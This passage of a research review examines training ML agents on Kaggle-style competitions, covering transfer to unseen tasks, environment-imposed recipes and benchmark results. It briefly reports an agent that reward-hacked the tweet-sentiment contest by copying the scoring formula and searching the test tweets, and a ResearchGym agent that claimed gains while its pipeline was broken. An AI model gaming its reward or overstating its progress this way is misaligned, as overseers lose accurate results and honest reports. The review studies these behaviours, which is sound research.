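Liu and colleagues, at Meta, tested transfer to different environments directly, though not on machine learning tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on one of four text environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The four were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household and a simulated science laboratory. In their early experiments, performance rose in the training environment but fell in unseen ones. Similarity between environments was a poor predictor of transfer. For example, training on the box puzzle prepared the model better for the laboratory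 than training on the household did, even though the laboratory tasks resemble the household ones.

Training preserved the model's other abilities better in environments that gave it more information to take in and required longer plans. Because this pattern came from only four environments, the researchers tested one of the two factors directly. They added small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the model saw, so that it had to pick out what mattered, and its performance in unseen environments improved. If ML agents respond the same way, competitions that can't be solved without inspecting the data would teach them more general skill than a larger number of ordinary competitions.

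## What happened when agents were trained on competition tasks

Three research groups have publicly described their competition training, unlike the developers of the 2025 models. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one contest at a time. In *ML-Agent* (2025), Liu, Chai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine tasks and tested it on ten others. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by the Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained partly on a large pool of Kaggle contests. Scores rose in all three projects, but higher scores alone don't show whether an agent gained general skill or more practice with a few familiar methods.

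### One model for each contest

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and trained a separate copy on each of 12 MLE-bench contests. Seven contests mainly use text, three use tables and two use photographs of plants. Each copy trained for one to three days on eight GPUs, until its reward stopped rising. The reward for a working script was its score on the contest's test data. After training, each copy wrote 128 scripts for the same contest, and the researchers reported the best one.

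The trained copies scored better than the untrained model on all 12 contests. On leaf classification, the error fell from 0.884 to 0.124. The researchers also compared the trained copies with much larger models running under AIDE, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a GPT-4o agent that ran for 100 hours. They report that the trained small model had the best final result on 8 of the 12 contests, but their published scores put it first on 7. On average it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22%.

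The comparison favours the small model. It learned from test scores that AIDE never sees, and the researchers chose the best of its 128 scripts by test score, while AIDE must choose its submission using its own validation results. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can find a good script for a known contest, but it gives no evidence about new contests because the researchers held none out. They leave training one agent on many tasks and testing it on new ones to future work.

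The choice of contests also limits the result. The researchers kept only those where the untrained model wrote at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. This excluded 63 of the 75 MLE-bench contests, so the study can't show how training would have gone on them. A small model's few valid scripts probably use the methods it knows best from pretraining, so it is more likely to produce nothing valid when a contest needs something unusual. The rule therefore probably removes many atypical tasks, which the break-even example in the previous section suggests an agent needs in order to learn more than the recipe.

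The contests that pass the selection rule aren't trivial, because a valid solution can still be very poor. On a contest about matching phrases from patents, the untrained model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.065 with the right answers, and training raised it to 0.527. Training could clearly improve the model's use of methods it could already run, but the selection rule excludes most of the cases that would show whether training could teach it a method it had never managed to run.

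Competition rewards don't always lead to a standard recipe. In a contest to find the words that express a tweet's sentiment, an early version of the agent stopped using machine learning altogether. It copied the scoring formula into its script and searched the test tweets for the phrase that scored best. The researchers attribute this to the sparse reward, which gave the agent no credit for partial progress toward a working model. They then added the small rewards for completed stages.

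### What carried over to unseen tasks

ML-Agent is a better test of transfer. Four of its nine training tasks use images, three use tables, one uses text and one involves classifying papers in a citation network. Liu and colleagues chose simple training tasks with small datasets so that experiments would finish quickly, and tested the agent on ten generally harder MLE-bench contests. In every task, the agent receives a working script and tries to improve it. It describes each change in words, and a second language model edits the code.

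The 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate 10,000 example runs by an agent using GPT-4o-mini. To make the runs varied, the researchers had a language model list at least 100 ideas for improving a script, kept the ten least alike, and gave each run one to three of these to start with. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model saw a moment from one of the example runs, proposed a single action and received a reward. An invalid action or a coding error earned −1. A valid action that changed no code, such as reading a file, earned 0, as did running out of memory. A successful edit earned

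*R* = (*m*(after) − *m*(before)) / (*m*(best) − *m*(start))

where *m*(before) and *m*(after) are the scores on either side of the edit, *m*(start) is the score of the supplied script and *m*(best) is the best human score. An edit that closes a tenth of the gap between the supplied script and the best human earns 0.1.

This reward depends only on each action's immediate result, so reading the data earns nothing even when it leads to a much better edit two steps later. Reading is safe, though. An edit that crashes 5% of the time has to close a little over 5% of the gap, on average, when it works, or it earns less than reading a file. Reinforcement learning under this reward therefore teaches the agent which edits are likely to help and unlikely to crash. It can't teach the agent that examining the data helps later, though the agent may have learned that from the runs it imitated.

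After training, the agent improved on the supplied script by an average of 18.0% on three of the training tasks and 15.9% on the ten unseen tasks. The untrained model, using the same scaffold, averaged improvements of 1.0% and 1.6%. The trained agent's gains were uneven, however, so the similar averages may overstate how well its skill transferred to unseen tasks.

| Unseen contest | Untrained model, gain (%) | ML-Agent, gain (%) |
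|---|---|---|
| Recognising individual whales | 12.3 | 72.9 |
| Cleaning up scanned documents | 2.1 | 52.4 |
| Leaf classification | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| Matching patent phrases | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Scoring essays | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Identifying authors | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Detecting insults | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | −6.3 | 1.4 |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Toxic comments | −0.1 | 0.0 |

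The whale and document contests supply 79% of the summed gain, and the median gain is only 1.8%. The gains are uneven partly because each is calculated by dividing the improvement by the starting score. The score on the toxic comments contest can't exceed 1, so a script that starts at 0.97 can gain at most about 3%, while a script that starts very low can double its score. Still, ML-Agent beat the untrained model on all ten contests, so the training did teach it something that carried over. It also beat the untrained model on five more contests, including one on audio and one on stock prices, but on four of those it ended within 1% of the supplied script.

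Liu and colleagues also skipped the imitation stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B. The agent gained 13% on the training tasks and lost 12% on the unseen ones, the clearest case of overfitting to competition tasks in any of these studies. Imitation alone left the agent close to zero on unseen tasks, so the 16% gain needed both stages. The imitation stage may have helped by showing the model varied ideas in the example runs or by teaching it the required format for its actions, and no experiment separated the two.

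The number of training tasks also mattered. The average gain on unseen tasks was about 3% with three tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, 6% with six and 16% with nine. This is some evidence that a larger pool produces more general skill, but nine tasks is very few, and the agent's gains depend heavily on two contests.

ML-Agent normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, reflecting on the last result, updating its plan, noting which of its claims the results have confirmed and explaining its next step. A version trained to give only the action did worse on all 12 tasks in a comparison that left out the whale contest. Its average gain was 9.5% on the three training tasks, compared with 18.0% for the normal version, and 4.1% on the nine unseen tasks, compared with 9.6%. This is some evidence that ML-Agent learned general skill, because an agent that had only memorised a list of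 good edits would have little use for reflection. But writing more before each choice also gives a small model more computation, which could help whether or not the model learns anything from its results.

The Agents-A1 team trained on many more contests. It combined tasks from MLE-Dojo with finished Kaggle contests, which its software converted automatically by splitting the public data into new training and test sets and writing a local grader. The team ran a teacher model under a tree-search scaffold similar to MLEvolve, kept the runs that ended with a valid and competitive submission, and trained its own model to imitate them, along with examples from other fields such as web search and science. In the final stage, it transferred skills from several specialist models into one. The team used reinforcement learning for search, instruction following and tool use, but doesn't describe using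 it on competitions.

On MLE-bench Lite, the medal rate rose from 24.2% for the original Qwen3.5 model to 39.4% after imitation and 43.9% after the final stage. With three runs on each of 22 contests, those rates correspond to 16, 26 and 29 medals. The gain from imitation is large, but the three medals added in the final stage could easily be due to chance.

The team says that its varied pool, which it can keep refreshing, reduces overfitting to any fixed benchmark. This is plausible, and ML-Agent's results with three, six and nine tasks are consistent with it, but the team doesn't test it. A test would train one model on a fixed benchmark and another on the varied pool, then compare them on contests that appeared later. The training and test contests may also overlap, because MLE-Dojo's own test suite includes the Lite contests and the team doesn't mention removing them when it describes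 its data. Splitting a contest's data again prevents a model from learning the answers for particular rows, but the model can still learn which method won by imitating a winning run.

Imitation also passes the scaffold's influence to the student model. When the teacher's scaffold suggests certain model families, the teacher's successful runs use them, and a student trained on those runs may keep using them under any other scaffold. The filter strengthens this effect because it keeps competitive runs and discards unusual attempts that failed.

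In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (March 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five settings, none of them about machine learning: an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Skill transferred well to harder tasks in the same setting but poorly to other settings. Training the larger model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Models gained 15 to 79 points in the setting they trained in, while their average change in the other four was between −3 and +7 points. Training the larger model in the grid world cut its score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3.

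ML-Agent's ten unseen contests are closer to harder tasks in a familiar setting than to a new setting. The data are new, but the agent has the same tools, the same action format, a working script to start from and one score to improve. Xi and colleagues found that training on a mixture of settings gave consistently strong results across all of them. The Agents-A1 pool contains a wide variety of contests, but nearly all of its machine learning tasks share the competition format, so for this question it is a broad sample of one kind of setting.

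### Recipes built into the environment

An environment can determine which methods an agent uses before training starts. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example. Instead of writing code, its agents work with a set of 61 ready-made functions for loading data, cleaning it, building features, fitting models and making predictions. The model-fitting functions cover random forests, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and linear or logistic regression. The 15 tasks are tabular Kaggle contests that the researchers chose because these functions can solve them.

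Agents in this environment can use only tree-based and linear models, whatever language model drives them. If those count as two types, architecture entropy can't exceed 1 bit. Chittepu and colleagues restricted the list because tree-based models do well on tabular contests and because they wanted to study planning over long sequences of steps, for which the restriction is reasonable. They don't train a language model, but a developer who used the environment for training would be teaching an agent to choose among a handful of recipes, and reinforcement there couldn't lead it to any other method.

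The environment also fixes the order of work. One of its search methods rewards the agent for each completed stage, and a stage counts only after all the earlier ones are complete. The agent has to load the training and test tables, join them, remove missing values, encode the categories as numbers, split the tables again, fit a model and write a submission. Some of these stages make sense mainly in a contest. Removing missing values is often unnecessary for LightGBM, and joining the two tables assumes that the test rows already exist when the agent builds the model. A hospital predicting outcomes for next year's patients doesn't have those rows. The restrictions also hurt performance in the contests, since a simple agent that wrote its own code beat every tool-based method.

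In the study by Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, the prompt lists XGBoost and LightGBM among the installed packages and forbids any pretrained model that would have to be downloaded, because the machine has no internet access. That rules out the standard recipe for text and images. The model must also fit its plan and the whole script into 1,024 tokens. After training, one strong solution predicted which requests for free pizza on an online forum would succeed by feeding weighted word counts and facts about the user into a random forest. Another scored essays using word counts and LightGBM. These are sensible choices under the rules, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do with a free choice.

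ML-Agent's supplied scripts similarly restrict the choice, because each one already contains a model. In the published excerpts, the agent mostly adjusts the script it is given. On the document-cleaning contest, it changed the optimiser, then cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, saw the error rise from 0.084 to 0.262 and restored the old rate. On the essay contest, it considered switching to a more advanced text model, decided that the current setup wouldn't allow it, and changed how the script counts words. Undoing a harmful change shows that the agent responds to evidence. It seldom questions the supplied model, but this may be because of its instructions rather than habit.

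MLE-Dojo gives agents much more freedom. They write their own Python code, and they can inspect the data and check a script before submitting it. The environment influences them through its choice of tasks and its reward. Qiang and colleagues combined 68 contests from MLE-bench, 74 from the DSBench benchmark and 75 from Kaggle's website, removed duplicates, and set aside 150 for training and 50 for testing. They looked for lightweight tasks of moderate difficulty that many people had completed. Popular contests usually have many public notebooks, so this selection favours problems with a well-known solution.

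The reward is the share of human competitors the agent beats, *s* = 1 − *p*/*N*, where *p* is its place and *N* is the number of entries on the leaderboard. The environment averages this over Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. Qiang and colleagues chose this reward because it puts every contest on the same scale from 0 to 1, whatever the metric. It also makes the value of an improvement depend on how many competitors the agent passes. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 entrants submit the same public notebook, 200 do better and 200 do worse. An agent that scores just below the notebook comes 801st and gets a reward of about 0.20. A tiny improvement that takes it just above the notebook moves it to 201st and raises its reward to about 0.80.

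On a crowded contest, this reward is high for copying the popular recipe and adding a small refinement. But if most people used the recipe on an atypical contest and did badly, an agent that found a better approach would overtake nearly all of them and receive almost the full reward, however small its lead in raw score. Rank could therefore encourage general skill if the pool contained enough contests of this kind, but the preference for popular tasks of moderate difficulty makes that less likely. Qiang and colleagues tested eight existing language models in their main experiments and trained none, so the effect of the reward on a model's choice of methods is unknown.

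### The missing count of methods

None of the studies covered here counted which methods an agent chose before and after competition training. This is a central gap, because an increase in standard recipes during training would be the most direct evidence that competitions create the habit of using them. The two closest sets of published measurements are about something else.

In the study by Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, the average running time of scripts for the pizza contest fell steeply during training, until the agent settled on a logistic regression that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. When training corrected for running time, the agent found slower and better solutions such as gradient boosting, though its scripts still tended to get faster over time. Falling run times suggest that the agent's choices narrowed, but a script can also become faster by training the same model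 for fewer rounds. The agent also trained on a single contest, where the reward favors settling on one good method, so the results can't show whether it would carry that method to a contest where the method does badly.

The other is a count of words in ML-Agent's edit instructions. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 instructions, matched each verb with the nouns it applied to, and found more distinct nouns per verb after the imitation stage than in the original model. The agent's requests had become more varied, but it was not necessarily trying more types of model, since "increase the batch size" and "increase the dropout rate" count as different nouns and neither changes the model type. The count also doesn't cover the later reinforcement learning stage, which theory suggests would narrow the choices. For Agents-A1, the published comparison between the original and trained models gives only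 scores.

A proper count of methods wouldn't be expensive. Training ML-Agent cost about $323 in total, including the example runs, and there are three versions of the model to compare: the original, the one after imitation and the one after reinforcement learning. Each could write first drafts for the same unseen contests under the same neutral scaffold, starting from an empty file because a supplied script would largely determine the method. Nobody would need to run the drafts, because only their methods would be counted. With 50 drafts per version, a rise in LightGBM's share from 40% to 60% on one contest would be about two standard errors, which is barely detectable. Over ten contests, the same rise would be more than six standard errors if the drafts were independent.

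The labels should come from the code rather than the plan. Audran-Reiss and colleagues labelled plans in their first-draft counts, which works if the code follows the plan. The small model in the reinforcement learning study didn't always follow its plans. For the essay contest, it planned to process the text with a transformer from timm, a library of image networks, and pass the result to LightGBM, but its script used only word counts and LightGBM. Labelling the plan would have recorded a hybrid approach, although the code followed a familiar recipe.

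The count would also need to include atypical contests, since choosing tree models more often points to a habit only on tables where those models do badly. A second model, given the same amount of reinforcement learning on coding problems unrelated to competitions, would help separate the effect of the contests from the general narrowing that reinforcement learning causes in language models.

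## How the recipes fare on old, new and unusual competitions

How much an agent loses by defaulting to trees depends on how well newer methods now do.

### Trees against newer methods on tables

Gradient-boosted trees were the usual first choice for tables for years, but two alternatives have caught up. One is neural networks designed for tables, such as RealMLP and TabM, which now have much better designs and default settings. The other is tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many other tables. They take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the missing labels without training on that table.

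In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with a continually updated leaderboard, trees were still strong. Neural networks matched them when given more time and combined in ensembles, and foundation models did best on smaller datasets. *TabPFN-3* (May 2026), written by the developers of one foundation model, goes further, stating that such models have displaced trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks.

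The developers have an interest in that conclusion, but *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order on TabArena with a different foundation model, TabICLv2. The table gives head-to-head Elo ratings. For the single families, the researchers tried 200 settings and averaged a good selection of them.

| Method | Type | Elo rating |
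|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1573 |
| AutoGluon 1.4 | Ensemble of several tree models and simple neural networks | 1535 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1502 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1414 |
| LightGBM | Gradient-boosted trees | 1402 |

On the usual Elo scale, TabICLv2's 171-point lead over LightGBM means that it wins on about 73% of datasets, but the lead doesn't measure the size of those wins. LightGBM alone is no longer the best first choice for tables like these. The fuller recipe, an ensemble of several tree models, does much better. AutoGluon, which builds such ensembles automatically, would still beat TabICLv2 on about 45% of datasets. Trees also remain more useful on large tables, where Sergazinov and colleagues found that TabICLv2 lags behind.

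These ratings come from an easy kind of test. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), all 51 TabArena tasks are IID, meaning the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. In many contests and most real uses, the test rows date from a later period than the training rows.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve an XGBoost model that predicts late flights. The training flights were from 2005, and the agents could check their progress on labelled flights from 2006. The hidden test set of a million flights was also from 2006. On flights from 2007, the finished models kept only a third of their gain over the starting code. Much of the agents' tuning had suited 2006 in particular, and no score on data from that year could have revealed this. The study includes no other type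 of model, so it doesn't show whether tree-based models lost more than the alternatives would have.

### How much agents can add to a tuned model

Sergazinov and colleagues also tested whether an agent could improve on the standard settings for tabular models. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, the code for five model families and asked it to write alternatives to each part, such as new column transformations or different optimisers, without seeing any of the datasets. An ordinary tuning program then searched over these alternatives on 45 datasets.

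Tuned single models improved only slightly, by an average of 0.5% for neural networks, 0.8% for LightGBM and 0.5% for TabICLv2. On tables with numeric targets, LightGBM gained about 2% on the small and medium ones and lost 0.4% on the large ones. RealMLP, whose developers had already tuned its defaults across many datasets, barely changed or got slightly worse. Changing a standard model therefore seems to help little once it is well tuned. Because the agent never saw the data, the experiment doesn't show how much it could have improved results by building features from knowledge of a particular problem.

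The researchers also let an agent edit a neural network's script freely for 50 rounds on each of four datasets. This cost $20 to $50 per dataset and ended 0.1% behind ordinary tuning, whereas the tuning program gained 1.3% when it used alternatives the agent had written in advance. Sergazinov and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the free-running agent settling on a narrow set of techniques. When instructed to aim for coverage, Claude Code had written about 60 alternatives for the same network, and nearly all of them appeared in the best configuration for at least one dataset, so the narrowness here came more from the way the agent worked than from the techniques its language model could produce.

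### Old leaderboards and recent ones

Audran-Reiss and colleagues observed that agents under AIRA beat the best human entries in some old contests. Their example, a contest to detect insults in online comments, ended more than a decade ago, before the pretrained text networks that agents now fine-tune existed. Beating that leaderboard is stronger evidence of better tools than of a skilful agent. In contests from after 2022, performance dropped sharply and most agents won no medals.

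In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) compared old and recent contests using Kaggle's leaderboards. Their benchmark has 15 MLE-bench Lite contests from 2013 to 2022 that still accept late entries, and 11 contests from 2024 and 2025.

Kulibaba and colleagues first ran six combinations of scaffold and language model once each on the older contests. They graded each result on Kaggle and on MLE-bench, which takes its test sets from the original training data. The percentages they report correspond to 18 medals on MLE-bench and 9 on Kaggle, out of 90 attempts. They conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates. But only three attempts won medals on both. If MLE-bench were merely more lenient, all nine attempts that won medals on Kaggle would have won them on MLE-bench too, so a good deal of the disagreement is probably chance.

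No agent won a medal on the 11 recent contests, so the researchers reported the share of human entrants each agent beat, counting a failed run as zero. Every agent had six hours and three attempts per contest. ML-Master and R&D-Agent are scaffolds that explore several approaches and reuse what they learn, and the researchers built KompeteAI themselves. ML-Master ran on DeepSeek R1 and the others on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

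| Agent | Humans beaten, older contests (%) | Humans beaten, recent contests (%) | Recent contests with no valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6 | 14.0 | 4 of 11 |
| ML-Master | 41.2 | 10.4 | 3 of 11 |
| MLE-STAR | 37.3 | 7.6 | 4 of 11 |
| R&D-Agent | 35.0 | 6.9 | 5 of 11 |
| AIDE | 32.5 | 3.1 | 9 of 11 |

Much of the collapse comes from agents failing to submit anything valid. On three recent contests, no agent made a valid submission in any attempt. Two of these use ordinary tables, one to predict survival after stem-cell transplants and the other to predict how well game-playing programs do against each other. Gradient-boosted trees are a natural first choice for both, so an unsuitable recipe probably didn't cause those failures. Failed submissions don't explain the whole collapse, since KompeteAI beat only 22% of entrants on average in the seven contests where it did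 submit. All of these agents ran on language models from 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may do better.

### Entering contests that were still open

*CoMind* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results on new contests. Its agent system, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, entered eight Kaggle contests that were open in 2025, and its predictions were scored on the real leaderboards. It placed 4th of 1,966 teams in a contest from Kaggle's Playground practice series, 26th of 1,037 in Impostor Hunt, and 35th of 788 in a contest on detecting aneurysms. Its worst result relative to the number of teams was 22nd of 167, and on average it placed in the top 7.35%.

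These contests had no winners yet, so the language model can't have learned their winning solutions in pretraining. But it did have help from other competitors, because CoMind reads the notebooks and discussions that entrants publish during a contest. It then proposes changes and has four coding agents test them in parallel, for up to 24 hours. A slightly improved copy of a popular notebook can rank high on a crowded leaderboard, as the example of MLE-Dojo's reward showed.

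CoMind also beat the best public notebook in five of the eight contests, which is more impressive. Even that may not require a new idea, since averaging the predictions of several public notebooks can be enough, and averaging is part of the standard recipe.

Access to public notebooks doesn't by itself make an agent strong. In a separate test on 20 older contests, Li and colleagues gave AIDE the most popular public notebook for each contest. AIDE then beat 47% of human entrants on average, compared with 51% without the notebook. The notebook raised its average from 48% to 67% on the four tabular contests but lowered it from 61% to 16% on the three text classification contests. CoMind beat 67% overall, and its results dropped significantly when the researchers removed its access to public material.

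Comparing CoMind's rankings with KompeteAI's 14% overstates the difference between the two systems. Kulibaba and colleagues chose contests with large prizes and many active entrants for KompeteAI, while two of CoMind's eight had fewer than 70 teams. CoMind also had four times as long per contest, and its rankings were recorded before the contests finished, so other teams could still overtake it.

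### A contest that the recipe doesn't cover

Results grouped by year mix many kinds of problem, so a single contest that no standard recipe covers shows more clearly what an agent does without a recipe.

*SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) included one such contest, the 2022 programming contest of the database conference SIGMOD. The data are 1,215,129 records in several languages, and different records may describe the same thing in different words. Entrants must return two million pairs of records that probably match, and they are scored on recall, the share of the true matches that appear among those pairs.

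The task is to find records that match, so there is no column to predict. The closest familiar approach would be to train a classifier to predict whether two records match. But the records form about 738 billion pairs, and a program that checked a million pairs per second would need eight and a half days. A workable solution first extracts a few reliable features from the messy text, such as a brand name and a size, and then compares only records that share them, a step database researchers call blocking.

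The difficulty is easy to miss because the labelled sample has only 2,006 records, which form about two million pairs. A program can compare all of these pairs quickly, so a method that is impractical on the full dataset looks fine on the sample. An agent has to work out from the size of the full dataset that it needs a different method.

The researchers tested AIDE and mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent that ran on GPT-4.1 with a budget of $5. The agents produced working programs only after the researchers gave them explicit requirements, constraints and prohibitions, as well as the organisers' baseline solution. These programs still exceeded the contest's time limit.

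| Solution | Recall |
|---|---|
| Fourth-placed contest entry | 0.322 |
| Fifth-placed contest entry | 0.238 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.099 |
| AIDE | 0.043 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.001 |

Both agents would have done better by submitting the baseline unchanged. In one failed attempt, mini-SWE-agent tried to compare every pair. An agent with a few familiar approaches and little judgement about when they apply would behave this way, but a small budget and a weaker language model could produce the same result.

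The researchers then replaced steps in AIDE's program with code that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote from short instructions summarising expert knowledge, and recall rose from 0.043 to 0.163. As with Jin and colleagues' notes from past contests, a language model wrote much better code once someone told it what to aim for. The improved program still found only half as many matches as the fourth-placed entry.

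Agents did well on some of the study's other unfamiliar tasks. On predicting empathy in social media conversations, mini-SWE-agent scored 0.690, against 0.665 for the expert program from the original research paper. On improving predictions for Indigenous patients in Brazilian health data, it scored 0.650 against the expert's 0.653. On the well-known Kaggle contest to predict house prices, AIDE's error was 0.165 against the expert's 0.158, well within the variation between runs. But on predicting the ratings of Scrabble players, the better agent's error was 30% higher than the expert's. The Scrabble data comes in three linked tables, one with two million turns, which have to be combined to produce useful features. Across these few tasks, agents fell behind when most of the work was preparing the data, whether or not the task came from Kaggle.

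The comparison overstates how well the agents did, because it leaves out programs that crashed or gave poor results. At least one of the two agents failed to produce a runnable or correct program on six of the seven tasks.

Some of the faults look like competition habits. The agents often joined the training and test rows, a common step in contests, then rescaled columns or filled in missing values using both, which leaks information from the test data into training. Ovcharenko and colleagues suspect that language models learned the pattern from Kaggle code, which would make pretraining the cause. AIDE's scaffold could also have encouraged it, since its prompts describe Kaggle-style tasks. But mini-SWE-agent, whose scaffold is for general software work, made the same kind of mistake on a film revenue task. Training on competition tasks could also be the cause, since a competition grader wouldn't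 penalise the practice.

### Why results are weaker on recent contests

Ovcharenko and colleagues suggest that agents do better on old contests because their language models have read the solutions. In the original MLE-bench results from Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o, whose pretraining data ended in late 2023, won no medals in contests launched after 2022. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o won few medals overall and only a small group of the contests were recent. Chan and colleagues also found that disguising the contests barely changed GPT-4o's medal rate, which makes simple recall unlikely.

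The KompeteAI results also suggest that the main problem was not a lack of solutions in the training data. Six of the 11 recent contests ended in 2024, before the January 2025 knowledge cutoff that Google gives for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agent beat 16% of entrants on those six and 12% on the five that ended later. If missing solutions were the main problem, the gap should have been much larger. However, the two latest of the six ended in December 2024, so their solutions may also be missing from the training data, and a difference this small on so few contests could be chance.

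More general knowledge seems to help, as CoMind's use of current notebooks shows. KompeteAI also looks up papers and solutions to similar contests. With these lookups, it beat 14.0% of entrants on recent contests and 47.6% on older ones. Without them, it beat 11.6% and 45.0%. The loss was about 2.5 percentage points in both cases, so a lack of outside ideas explains little of the gap between recent and older contests.

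Dataset size also explains little, at least in this benchmark, because Kulibaba and colleagues chose small datasets, averaging 0.45 GB for the recent contests and 0.35 GB for the older ones. Computing time is a more likely explanation. Several recent contests involve the output of chatbots, such as predicting which of two answers people prefer. Strong entrants fine-tune large language models for these contests, but KompeteAI stopped any script after 30 minutes. Li and colleagues attributed CoMind's poor results on text-to-text contests to its attempts to fine-tune large models, which often didn't finish within the one-hour limit.

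Stronger human opponents probably explain much of the fall in rank. In the 2024 essay-scoring contest, which drew 2,708 teams, 0.8347 earned bronze and 0.8358 earned gold. Entrants can spend months on a contest, use outside data and build on one another's notebooks. An agent that applies the same recipe for six hours will finish below most of them even if it makes no mistakes.

The older contests show a hint of the same effect, in which applying a recipe competently gives an agent no advantage when nearly everyone uses it. On two Tabular Playground contests from 2021 and 2022, where tree-based models are the obvious choice, the five agents beat between 13% and 43% of entrants. On the older contest to tell dogs from cats, three of the five beat at least 84%.

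A low rank on a recent contest is therefore weak evidence that the recipe is unsuitable. The SIGMOD contest is much better evidence, because the agents did worse than a simple baseline there, not only worse than strong competitors. Kulibaba and colleagues could test which explanation is right by having an engineer write and submit a plain script that follows the standard recipe for each of the 11 recent contests. If these scripts also beat only about 20% of entrants, strong opponents would explain most of the agents' poor results. If the scripts finished near the middle, the agents would be failing to carry out the recipe.

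## How agents behave on research problems

The SIGMOD contest had no standard recipe, but it supplied a dataset, a metric and a deadline. Research problems provide less of this structure. Some require a method that scores better than a published one, so there is still a metric but no standard pipeline to follow. Others supply only a question, and the agent has to decide which experiments would answer it.

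### One idea under several names

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds research tasks from five papers that earned prominent places at 2025 conferences. Each task includes the paper's data, evaluation code and comparison methods, but not the method the paper proposed. The agent has to come up with its own method and beat the strongest comparison method. In the main experiment, the agent used GPT-5 and ran three times per task, with 12 hours, one GPU, $10 of model calls and a web search that blocked the original papers.

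One task is continual learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages without forgetting the earlier ones. The agent proposed methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, and all four combine the same two parts. Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. Importance-based regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier stages, typically with a term like this:

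(λ/2) · Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier stages, *F*ᵢ estimates how important the weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ELoRA and RS-LoRA also estimate *F*ᵢ in the same way. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on this task, and every one followed the template. The other four tasks showed much the same pattern.

| Task | What the agent's methods had in common |
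|---|---|
| Matching images with text when the queries differ from the training data | All adjust the model during use so that its matches become more confident |
| Explaining predictions on time series | Four of five are variants of Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input |
| Splitting materials science text into tokens | All three protect chemical terms with pattern-matching rules |
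| Choosing which past experience a reinforcement learner replays | Four of five favour moments where the choice of action is critical |

On some of these tasks, the agent converged on the same family of methods as the human experts. The published solution for continual learning is a low-rank adapter method, and the one for time series is a version of Integrated Gradients. Garikaparthi and colleagues say the comparison methods in the supplied code often influenced the agent's early choice. Possible causes of this convergence therefore include the environment as well as the language model's habits. Nobody has measured how similar 20 researchers' proposals would be, given the same code and 12 hours.

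The tokenization task is better evidence of narrowness. The human researchers collected thousands of documents, built a new dataset from them and fine-tuned a model on it, while the agent always wrote pattern-matching rules. The data in a Kaggle contest are usually fixed, so an agent trained on contests would have little reason to gather more. A budget of $10 and 12 hours also discourages it.

Only one of the 15 runs beat the supplied methods. It was on the time-series task and apparently used another variant of Integrated Gradients, so staying with a familiar family of methods did not rule out a good result. On one version of the main metric it scored 0.589 against 0.463 for the published solution, but on the other it lost, 0.525 to 0.602. Averaging the ratios of its scores to the published solution's puts it 7% ahead.

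The researchers also gave the agent a short description of the withheld idea, in one run per task. None of these runs beat the supplied methods either. The hint seemed to help on tokenization, where the score reached 83% of the published result, compared with 49% in the best ordinary run. On the replay task, the agent's plan described the idea correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and the learner ended at about 2% of the published result. During that run, the agent predicted that returns "should improve substantially" and kept adjusting the broken pipeline while returns stayed near zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas limits the agent more than finding them. If so, an agent has a practical reason to stay with methods it can get to run.

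### Stacking known techniques

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, examined how often agents' best work contains a new idea. They ran seven language models from the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts from a correct but deliberately weak program, and an automatic verifier scores the agent's final version between 0 and 1, using an expert's solution as a reference. Seven tasks involve developing models. The rest involve speeding up systems, writing code for graphics processors and solving puzzles, so the results apply more to engineering research in general than to machine learning.

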